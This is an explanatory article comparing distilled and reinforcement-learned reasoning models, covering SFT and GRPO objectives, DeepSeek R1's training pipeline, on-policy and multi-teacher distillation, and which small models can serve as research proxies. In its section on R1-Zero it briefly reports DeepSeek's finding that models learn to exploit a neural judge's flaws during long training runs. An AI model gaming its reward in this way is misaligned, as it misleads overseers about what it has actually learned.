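# Distilled and Reinforcement-Learned Reasoning Models: Can One Stand In for the Other in Research?

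## What are distilled and RL-trained reasoning models, and why does one stand in for the other?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often thousands of words, before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, which it released for anyone to download. Two kinds of training produce such models. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts problems and an automatic checker rewards correct attempts. In distillation, a model learns to predict, piece by piece, reasoning written by a stronger model.

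Most of the reasoning models that people want to understand owe their abilities at least partly to reinforcement learning. But much of the published work on how reasoning models work internally examines small distilled ones, because they take little compute to run. Researchers then often speak of "reasoning models" in general. Generalizing this way needs justification, since the two kinds of training optimize a network for quite different things.

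### Tokens, activations and the chain of thought

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The network is a stack of layers. Each position in the text has its own vector (a list of numbers), and each layer uses the vector to compute a result, then adds that result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The numbers the network computes while processing an input are its activations, which vary with the input. Only training changes its weights, also called parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the residual stream has 4,096 entries at each position and passes through 32 layers.

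A base model is the product of pretraining, the long first phase in which a network learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A base model can already write some step-by-step working if the prompt invites it. This text between the question and the final answer is called the chain of thought. It helps because each token the model writes becomes input for later tokens, so the model can build on earlier results. Reasoning models make far heavier use of it. On a set of 2024 competition problems described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

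### Learning from a teacher's text

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a fixed set of example texts and raises the probability that the model gives to each next token in them. When a stronger model (the teacher) wrote the reasoning in those texts, the model that comes out is a distilled model, or student. Interconnects' *RL backlog*, a newsletter post on training methods, points out that "distillation" covers any training on a stronger model's outputs, whatever the loss function, though in practice it usually means SFT. For a question $x$ and a teacher's text $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the quantity that training drives down is

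$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, gives to the teacher's next token after the question and all the earlier tokens. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a loss of this form for the case that matters here, a base model fine-tuned on the reasoning of a model that learned by reinforcement. A token to which the student already gives probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum. One at probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The correction is therefore largest where student and teacher disagree.

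In this procedure, the student trains only on the teacher's text, without using the teacher's activations or the probabilities the teacher gave to tokens it did not choose. Long reasoning often contains mistakes that are later corrected, such as a wrong equation followed by "Wait" and a repair. The loss weights all the text equally, so the student gains as much from predicting the wrong equation as from predicting the repair.

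### Learning from its own attempts

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples its own answers instead of copying supplied text, and a deterministic program marks them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives unit tests, answer checkers and theorem provers as examples of such programs. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes RLVR as a standard approach for mathematics and coding.

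Some rule has to turn the marks into changes of weights. DeepSeek introduced the most popular one, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and later used it for R1. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of about the same size to estimate how well a half-written answer will turn out. GRPO does without that network and compares answers with one another. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ answers, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

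$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation.

Take four answers of which only the first is right, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from it are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times; they average 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.433. The correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73. Each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Some software divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation, which gives +1.5 and −0.5 instead. The pattern is the same.)

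Every token in an answer then gets that answer's advantage. If the correct answer ran to 6,000 tokens, all 6,000 get +1.73, including those in false starts as well as those in the decisive step. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The full objective also clips how much a single update can change a token's probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) still described the same scheme, with groups of eight, in November 2026.

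If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with right-or-wrong rewards, the strength of a question's update scales exactly with the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ for $k$ correct answers out of $G$. This is 0.433 in the example above, 0.5 for an even split and zero for a unanimous group. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a problem the model solves 5% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight are therefore useless. Across Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of useless groups at 44%.

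RLVR with a right-or-wrong reward can only build on what the model already does occasionally, whereas distillation can train the student on steps from the teacher's text that it would almost never have written itself.

The version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* divides each answer's contribution to the training update by its number of tokens. Each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is therefore penalized a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this bias may cause part of the growth in answer length during RL. A student that learns to copy long reasoning also learns its length, whatever the cause.

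### What separates the two

SFT and GRPO do nearly the same arithmetic on a single token. *DeepSeekMath* writes both as one formula, in which the update is an average, over some source of text, of a coefficient times the direction that makes each token more likely. For SFT, the source is a fixed dataset and the coefficient is always 1. For GRPO, the source is the model's own current output and the coefficient depends on the reward. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) shows that, without the clipping and the division by the standard deviation, the part of the GRPO loss that concerns correct answers is the SFT loss on the model's own correct answers. GRPO still differs from SFT in that the model wrote the text itself and training also makes the tokens in its wrong answers less likely.

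Training on text that the model has just produced is called on-policy, and training on text from another source off-policy. The AI company Thinking Machines, in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, credits on-policy training with teaching a model to avoid its own mistakes more directly, and faults RL for its sparse feedback: an attempt teaches a fixed number of bits however many tokens it took. (The method in the title has the student write and the teacher score every token, which combines the two.)

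DeepSeek's figures illustrate how sparse the feedback in RL is. Its pure-RL model trained for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers, each with one mark for correctness and one for format. The dataset for its distilled students held 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens, each a separate training target. One pass through that dataset therefore provides roughly 800 targets for every answer marked in the RL run. This ratio somewhat overstates the advantage of imitation, because most tokens in a text are easy to predict and teach little.

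### How DeepSeek made R1 and its six students

The R1 project produced both kinds of model, and its pipeline is more complicated than the labels "RL-trained" and "distilled" suggest. *DeepSeek-R1* gives results for five checkpoints (saved versions of the network). The last column shows the percentage of problems each checkpoint solved in one attempt on AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians.

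| Checkpoint | Starts from | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | GRPO only | 77.9 |
| Dev1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | SFT on a few thousand "cold-start" examples | 59.0 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | GRPO on reasoning problems | 74.0 |
| Dev3 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | SFT on about 800,000 samples | 78.1 |
| R1 | Dev3 | GRPO on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 |

R1-Zero is the clearest example of an RL-trained model because DeepSeek applied RLVR directly to the base model, an approach called "zero-RL". During training, the model wrote 16 answers to each question and was rewarded for correct results and for putting its reasoning between the prescribed tags. DeepSeek did not use a neural network as a judge because it had found that models learn to exploit a judge's flaws in long training runs. Accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Answers grew longer, and words of reflection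 such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as a spontaneous change in how the model reasons. It may be, but DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at around step 8,200, which could partly explain the timing of the spike.

DeepSeek acknowledges that its pretraining data contained web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned some of their habits by imitation before RL began. As a check, the company ran RL on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Alibaba had released before o1 existed. After RL, that model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version, so RL seems able to raise scores without earlier exposure to reasoning-model text.

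R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For the cold start, DeepSeek sampled reasoning from R1-Zero and kept the samples that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational first person, a language model rewrote many more in the same style, and people checked the results. Fine-tuning on these examples considerably reduced the model's mathematical accuracy but made it much better at following instructions. The next stage, RL on reasoning problems with an added reward for staying in one language, recovered most of the lost accuracy.

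DeepSeek then used rejection sampling, having the model write several answers to each of a large set of problems and discarding those that were wrong, mixed languages or had unwieldy formatting. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 more samples covering writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, some of them reused from the training data of its ordinary chat model. Mathematics made up 49% of the total and code 26%. DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on the whole set to produce Dev3, then trained Dev3 with 1,700 steps of RL to produce R1. The last 400 steps also used reward models for helpfulness and safety. Most of the gain from this final RL stage was in instruction following and user preference.

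DeepSeek made the six students by fine-tuning open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on the same 800,000 samples, with two or three passes over the data for each model. It expected RL to improve the students substantially, but left it out to show what distillation could do alone.

One argument for using a student as a stand-in for R1 is that R1 was itself trained with both methods, first SFT on reasoning text and then RL. Its immediate predecessor, Dev3, was fine-tuned on the same dataset as the students, and that fine-tuning alone brought its AIME score within two points of the finished R1's. A student therefore has more in common with R1 than with R1-Zero or any other model trained with RL from start to finish.

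*DeepSeek-R1* gives two accounts of where the distilled students' reasoning samples came from. Its description of the dataset traces them to Dev2, the checkpoint after the first round of RL, while its appendix on distillation credits them to "DeepSeek-R1". If the dataset account, which is more detailed, is right, the students never trained on the finished R1's reasoning, and nothing from the last round of RL reached them. That round included the safety training, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek documents no safety-specific training for the students themselves. A student's chatty, self-questioning voice is also partly the work of annotators. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or no pronoun, while R1 writes "I" because the cold-start examples did. DeepSeek warns that R1's vivid style of thinking chiefly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

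### Why researchers use the small models

Researchers use distilled models in place of RL-trained ones mostly because distilled models are small enough to run on the hardware they have. A model's weights must fit in the memory of the processors that run it, and in the common 16-bit format each parameter takes two bytes. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so its weights take up 1,342 gigabytes and need 17 of the 80-gigabyte processors that data centres use. Halving the precision reduces that to nine. An 8-billion-parameter distilled model needs 16 gigabytes and fits easily on one. R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, but this reduces computation, not memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

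| Student | Model it started from | Weights at 2 bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 3 GB |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14 GB |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 GB |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 28 GB |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 64 GB |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 140 GB |

Research on a model's internals requires storage as well as access to the weights. Saving the residual stream of the 8-billion-parameter student at every layer takes about 262 kilobytes per token, so a single chain of thought of 10,000 tokens fills 2.6 gigabytes, and a study may need thousands of them. Retraining is even more expensive. DeepSeek estimated that R1-Zero's RL run took 101,000 processor-hours, or about $202,000 at rental prices, on top of the cost of the base model. Although a company can afford one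 such run, a university group usually can't afford to repeat it five times with one thing changed.

Many of the most interesting reasoning models are hard for researchers to access. OpenAI, for example, did not publish o1's weights and hid its raw chain of thought from users. The first wave of reasoning models also included few small ones trained with RL. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) observes that laboratories use RL for their largest models and distillation for the smaller ones in the same family. DeepSeek recommended its distilled models to researchers as a resource for studying the mechanisms of long reasoning, and researchers have used them that way. For example, *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) studies attention and internal mechanisms in the distilled R1 models.

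### Two tools for looking inside

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to cause a behaviour. Researchers usually find one by subtracting one average activation from another. Suppose the residual stream had only three entries, averaging (2, 1, 0) just before sentences in which the model retracts an earlier step and (0, 1, 1) before all other sentences. The difference, (2, 0, −1), is a candidate direction for backtracking. If adding it while the model writes produces more backtracking, and subtracting it produces less, the direction has some causal effect on the behaviour. The model may still backtrack through other mechanisms when no vector is added.

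A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. These features often have a recognizable meaning, which individual entries of the residual stream seldom do. At the word "Wait", an SAE might turn 4,096 numbers into 3.1 times feature 812, plus 1.4 times feature 20,377, plus a few dozen smaller terms. The researcher then collects the passages on which feature 812 is strongest, finds "Wait", "Hold on" and "let me double-check", and labels it "doubt". The label is a human guess from examples, and the feature might track only the words rather than doubt itself.

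### What a proxy claim asserts

When researchers study one model to learn about another, the model they study is the proxy and the model they draw conclusions about is the target. Papers seldom make this inference explicit. For example, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces reasoning models as a product of reinforcement learning, then states that such models encode reasoning behaviours as directions in activation space. One of the studies it cites for this, by Baek and Tegmark, has "distilled reasoning models" in its title. The general statement may well be true, but inferring it from distilled models assumes that proxy and target are alike in the relevant way, and "alike" can mean at least three things.

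Standing in can mean that the two models behave alike, solving similar problems, making similar errors and writing "Wait" in similar places. This is the easiest version to check, because it only requires running both models and reading their outputs. It also has some theoretical support. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* proves, for a simplified search task, that a base model fine-tuned on the traces of an RLVR-trained model can reach the answer with a similar amount of computation. Imitation can therefore teach efficient backtracking, at least where the student's problems resemble those in the traces.

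A stronger version of the claim is that the same internal mechanism produces the behaviour in both models. The SFT loss doesn't guarantee this, because it depends only on output probabilities, so two networks with the same outputs get the same loss whatever happens inside them. An RL-trained model might write "Wait" when some internal estimate of correctness drops. A distilled student could produce nearly the same text because it learned that "Wait" often follows phrases like "so the answer must be". But the two could also share a mechanism. All these models were pretrained on similar text, and if a base model already contains a usable signal of error, both kinds of training may link the behaviour to that signal. Deciding between these possibilities takes evidence beyond similar transcripts.

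The remaining version is that an intervention will have the same effect on the target as on the proxy, whether it is a steering vector, a cap on the length of reasoning, a new instruction or further training. Anyone who hopes to carry a method of control from a small model to a large one needs this to be true. This version is distinct from the other two. Cutting the chain of thought off after 500 tokens will probably hurt both models on hard problems even if their internal mechanisms are quite different. Two models may also share a mechanism for backtracking, but if the larger one has other ways to reach the same result, disabling that mechanism will severely impair the small model and barely affect the large one. A steering vector from R1-Distill-Llama-8B can't be used directly in R1, because it has 4,096 entries and R1's residual stream has 7,168, though the procedure for finding the vector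 might carry over.

In all three versions, a mismatch between a student and R1 is hard to interpret because they differ in much more than RL. R1 is about 84 times the size of the 8-billion-parameter student, has a different architecture and was pretrained differently. Interconnects raised a similar objection to DeepSeek's benchmark comparison of a distilled Qwen-32B with one trained by RL alone, arguing that the proper baseline would have been the same Qwen model put through the entire R1 recipe. To isolate the effect of distillation, a researcher needs two models that start from the same base and differ only in how they learned to reason.

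## Which models were really trained which way?

Comparing distillation with reinforcement learning (RL) requires knowing how each model was trained, and the names of open models don't reliably show this. Some small models share a name with an RL-trained flagship but had no RL, and several models known for their RL were distilled first. The table sorts the open models that appear most often in reasoning research. "Mixed" means SFT on reasoning text followed by RL.

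| Kind | Model | Started from | Training for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | R1-Distill, 1.5B to 70B | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models | SFT on about 800,000 samples |
| Distilled | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | Off-policy, then on-policy distillation; no RL |
| Zero-RL | R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | GRPO |
| Zero-RL | Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5 base models | PPO |
| Zero-RL | Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO without the length bias |
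| Zero-RL | SimpleRL-Zoo | Ten base models from several families | GRPO |
| Mixed | DeepScaleR-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO on mathematics |
| Mixed | Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Long RL run on several subjects |
| Mixed | AceReason-Nemotron, 7B and 14B | R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B and 14B | RL on mathematics, then on code |
| Mixed | QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Cold-start SFT, then RL |
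| Mixed | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 base models | SFT, DPO, then RLVR |
| Mixed | R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | SFT, then GRPO |
| Mixed, with explicit safety training | GPT-OSS-20B | Unreleased base model | SFT and RL, both partly on safety rules |

DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model to favour the better of two given answers. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* gives the three-stage post-training sequence for Olmo 3. Timbers and the podcast's host, Nathan Lambert, helped build the model at the research institute Ai2.

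OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B is unusual because it is a fairly small model with documented RL. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, OpenAI first used SFT to teach it to recall safety rules and reason about them, then used RL with a judge model that rewarded safe behaviour. For R1's safety training, DeepSeek instead used a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe.

### Small often means distilled

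Qwen3-8B is probably the entry most likely to mislead, because it shares a family name with models that were trained with RL. Alibaba put only Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B through all four stages of training after pretraining, which included GRPO on reasoning problems and a round of general RL. Qwen3-8B skipped the RL stages and learned from Qwen3-235B-A22B instead. A researcher who switches from R1-Distill-Llama-8B to Qwen3-8B to study an "RL-trained" model is therefore still studying a distilled one.

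Other families follow the same pattern. The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes 27B models trained with what the report calls pure RL, and 9B models that learned from the 27B ones. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model meant to run on a user's own device, which learned partly from the larger Muse Spark and partly by RL. The names Pistis and Muse Glimmer don't indicate how the models were trained.

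RL experiments on small models are therefore often experiments on mixed models. DeepScaleR, for instance, shows what RL adds to a network that already imitates R1, which may differ from what RL does to a base model. It is still useful for comparison because it has the same size, architecture and pretraining as R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so a difference between the two comes from the RL stage alone. Pairs matched this closely are rare. Distillation can also follow RL, as in *Latent-MOPD* (2026), where three RL-tuned 1.5B models from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's own lineage serve as its teachers.

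Even a zero-RL model may have learned from model-written text during pretraining. R1-Zero's base model had picked up model-written answers from the web, and some developers now add such text on purpose. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a pretraining stage of 4 trillion tokens, about 5% of which were synthetic reasoning data. That is roughly 200 billion tokens, more than 40 times the entire dataset used to train the R1-Distill models. Applying RLVR directly to this base model would produce a zero-RL model by the usual definition, but one trained on far more machine-written reasoning than any R1-Distill student saw during fine-tuning.

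### How on-policy distillation works

The second stage of Qwen3-8B's training and the training of several current flagships use on-policy distillation, a method between SFT and RL. The student generates an answer, and the teacher, without generating any text itself, computes its own probability for each token at each position in that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

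The usual loss is a reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, compute it at every position of an answer that the student has written. At position $t$, let $p_t(v)$ be the probability that the student gives to token $v$ after the question and its own text so far, and $q_t(v)$ the probability that the teacher gives to the same token. The divergence there is

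$$D_t = \sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. The loss is the average of $D_t$ over the positions in an answer, averaged again over questions and answers. The divergence is "reverse" because the student's probabilities do the weighting. The student therefore pays most for writing things the teacher would not write. In SFT it pays most for failing to predict things the teacher did write.

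Summing over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more is expensive, so many implementations look only at $y_t$, the token the student actually wrote, and give it the advantage

$$A_t = \log q_t(y_t) - \log p_t(y_t)$$

which takes the place of the GRPO advantage in existing RL software. Suppose a student, asked for 7 × 8, writes "It is 54".

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
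|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 54 | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |

Training barely changes the probabilities of the first two tokens and makes "54" much less likely. GRPO would have given all three tokens the same negative advantage, since the answer as a whole is wrong. The single-sample estimate of the loss is 0.94, the negative of the average advantage.

The full sum carries more information. If "54" and "56" are the only candidates for the third token, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 while the teacher gives them 0.03 and 0.97, the divergence there is 0.60 × 3.00 + 0.40 × (−0.89), or about 1.44. The teacher's high probability for "56" directly affects the update even though the student never generated that token.

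This procedure doesn't check the arithmetic. If the teacher had given "54" a probability of 0.90, the advantage would have been +0.41 and the student would have become more confident in a wrong answer. On-policy distillation is therefore still imitation, although the student trains on its own text, as in RL. The single-token version also shares a limit with RL, because a student that never writes "Wait" is never trained to write it. Laboratories usually run SFT first. *Muse Glimmer 30B* puts on-policy distillation between SFT and the later RL, and reports that this consistently gave better results than going straight from SFT to RL.

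Off-policy distillation can use plain SFT on the teacher's text, or it can train the student to match the teacher's full probabilities on that text. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compares the second method with on-policy distillation, so that the only difference is which model writes the text, and varies the direction of the KL divergence separately. Choosing between off-policy and on-policy distillation doesn't always affect accuracy much. On Geo3K, a set of geometry problems, the *Pistis Technical Report* gives 65.4% after off-policy SFT and 65.7% after on-policy distillation, compared with 70.2% for the teacher.

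### Merging specialists into one model

On-policy distillation began as a way to make small models from large ones. During 2026 it also became a way to finish large models, because RL on many subjects at once had run into trouble. Gains in one subject tend to cost accuracy in another, and training on the subjects in sequence lets earlier skills decay. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) avoids both problems by running RL on separate copies of the model:

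1. The developer fine-tunes the base model on a broad set of examples.
2. Several copies of the result each go through RL on one subject, such as mathematics or software engineering, and become specialists.
3. Another copy becomes the student. It answers questions from every subject, and for each question the matching specialist scores its tokens as described above.

Ma and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a 30-billion-parameter model, with specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. All the methods in the table started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. For their summary measure, they score each subject on a scale where that checkpoint is 0 and the specialist is 1, then average the three scores. IFBench tests instruction following, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs.

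| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFBench | SWE-bench Verified | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.4 | 54.5 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0 |
| RL specialists | 54.8 | 63.7 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 1 |
| MOPD | 51.5 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 0.937 |
| RL on all subjects together | 52.7 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 0.882 |
| Arithmetic on the specialists' weights | 49.4 | 64.0 | 78.2 | 48.8 | 0.857 |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 51.6 | 63.4 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 0.824 |
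| RL on one subject after another | 48.5 | 61.9 | 77.1 | 47.8 | 0.775 |

MOPD scores highest, but only slightly above joint RL. More than half of its lead in the summary score comes from SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 50.4% to joint RL's 48.8%, a difference of eight problems out of 500, each attempted once. The comparison with SFT is more relevant to the question of proxies, because both methods use the same teachers and differ only in how the student imitates them. SFT on the specialists' answers did better than the specialists at instruction following, but closed only 65% of the gap in software engineering, where MOPD closed 95%. Copying finished transcripts seems to work less well when a task takes dozens of steps and the student's early mistakes lead it into situations that the transcripts don't cover.

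MOPD also learned quickly, reaching the specialists' level in software engineering after about 30,000 samples, whereas joint RL needed its full 150,000 or more samples per subject to get close. MOPD's total doesn't include the 150,000 to 175,000 samples that each specialist had already trained on.

In the most informative experiment, which failed, Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist as the teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics. The student's score on AIME 2025 ended at 45.6%, about where it had started, and its score on AIME 2026 fell below the starting point. In a variant that compared student and teacher on the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed after about 18 steps and accuracy dropped below 1%. Both variants had worked with the original specialist. The larger model probably failed as a teacher because its predictions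 differed more from the student's. The average divergence per token at the start of training was about 0.19 for the larger model and 0.04 for the specialist, which had the same parent as the student.

A large distance between student and teacher doesn't always make on-policy distillation fail, since Qwen3-8B learned this way from a model nearly 30 times its size. But Qwen3-8B went through off-policy distillation first, which brings a student closer to its teacher, and Pistis uses a different divergence, which is bounded.

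### What the leading open models do

Xiaomi introduced MOPD in January 2026 with MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. After MOPD, the model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 89.3% to 94.1%, slightly above its specialist teacher's 93.9%, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.8% to 73.4%, against the specialist's 74.2%. Transfer was poorer on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, where the student reached 45.4% and its teacher, a specialist trained by SFT, had 51.7%. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, Xiaomi by default adds an ordinary GRPO-style reward to the teacher's signal, so the last stage combines distillation and RL.

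DeepSeek went further with V4, using on-policy distillation in place of the mixed-subject RL stage that had finished its previous model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes more than ten specialists, each trained with SFT and then GRPO, whose abilities are distilled into a single student through a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences. DeepSeek computes these over the full vocabulary because it found that the single-token shortcut gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable. Ma and colleagues, however, found the shortcut stable enough when teacher and student had the same parent. The larger V4 model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, has no reward for correct answers in its final-stage training objective.

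The Chinese company Zhipu AI used the method for a different purpose when training GLM-5. It ran RL in sequence, first on reasoning, then on tasks that need tools, then on general requests, and found that later stages eroded earlier skills. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a final round of on-policy distillation that recovers those skills, with the model's own checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5 among the adopters of MOPD, which is fair mathematically, but GLM-5's training did not combine separately trained subject specialists.

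Kimi K3, released by Moonshot AI in July 2026, is closer to DeepSeek's pattern. *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party research notes, describes SFT, then RL training of nine experts divided by subject and by how long they should think, then MOPD. Two lesser-known models, like DeepSeek's, use no outcome rewards in the merging stage. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists with automatic grading switched off, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a merging stage in which the divergence is the entire objective.

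*MOPD-Router* overstates the method's adoption by calling it a consensus among leading vendors. Interconnects counts Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the adopters but notes that MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026, still follows a recipe closer to R1's, with three specialist RL runs, SFT on the specialists' reasoning, and a final RL run. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 used joint RL, and its report does not mention MOPD.

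### A target that is itself partly distilled

In early 2025, a researcher using an R1-Distill model could describe the large model it stood in for as one that had learned to reason by its own trial and error, at least in its final stages of training. That description fits DeepSeek-V4's specialist models better than the released model, which finished its training by learning to match the specialists' probabilities token by token. Several of the leading open models are now partly distilled, so they no longer clearly belong to either group in an experiment that compares "distilled" with "RL-trained" models.

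This does not make R1-Distill a good stand-in for them. The student in MOPD has the same parent model as its teachers, is usually the same size, and trains on its own outputs. R1-Distill-Llama-8B learned from the finished text of a much larger, unrelated model. If RL builds some mechanism in a specialist teacher, it's plausible that a student with nearly the same weights will implement it in the same way, and less plausible that a small Llama will. We can't tell from the training recipe whether either does. Of the small models in the table, Qwen3-8B is closer to the new targets than R1-Distill is, since it at least had an on-policy stage.

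"Distillation" in these recipes mostly means learning from a company's own specialist models. People also use the word for training on a competitor's outputs, which may instead be contributing less over time. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026), argues that SFT on a stronger model's reasoning mainly gives a model its starting behaviour, for example when a laboratory enters a new field such as research physics and needs a first set of good answers. Laboratories then do a great deal of filtering, further SFT and RL, and Lambert thinks RL accounts for a growing share of final performance. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. The projects behind OpenThoughts, an open set of reasoning data, and Olmo have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers.

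Lambert doesn't measure these shares, and they would be hard to define. MiMo-V2-Flash scored 89.3% on AIME 2025 before MOPD, so later training seems to account for only five points. But its SFT answers came from Xiaomi's own specialized checkpoints, and if those had been trained with RL, part of the 89.3% is also due to RL, through imitation. R1 has the same ambiguity because its SFT data came from an earlier RL run.

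There is much less public information about closed models. OpenAI has said that large-scale RL produced o1, and GPT-OSS-20B had RL related to that of o3, a later OpenAI model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not describe the training of their strongest models in as much detail as DeepSeek or Xiaomi. The missing details include how much SFT there was, who or what wrote the text, whether the final stage merges specialists, and which smaller models in a family are students of larger ones. Open recipes are weak evidence of how closed models were trained. In the conversation with Timbers, Lambert says that the simple sequence behind Olmo 3 is not representative of what frontier laboratories do, and attributes part of the difference to the size of their organizations.

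Outsiders can't settle even narrower questions, such as whether Kimi K3 was distilled from a stronger model, although anyone can download its weights. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* notes that K3 scores near the best American models on popular benchmarks but lags in cybersecurity and mathematics, and suggests that distillation could explain the gap. Lambert replies that, given the timing, Anthropic's Fable 5 probably had no influence on K3 as a teacher. That leaves open whether older closed models did.

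## Do the two kinds of model solve the same problems in the same way?

A training recipe doesn't tell us how a model will behave. The simplest way to find out is to give both kinds of model the same problems, and DeepSeek did this with two models built on Qwen2.5-32B. It trained Qwen2.5-32B-Zero with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code and science questions. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had only the SFT on 800,000 samples. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, in percent:

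| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

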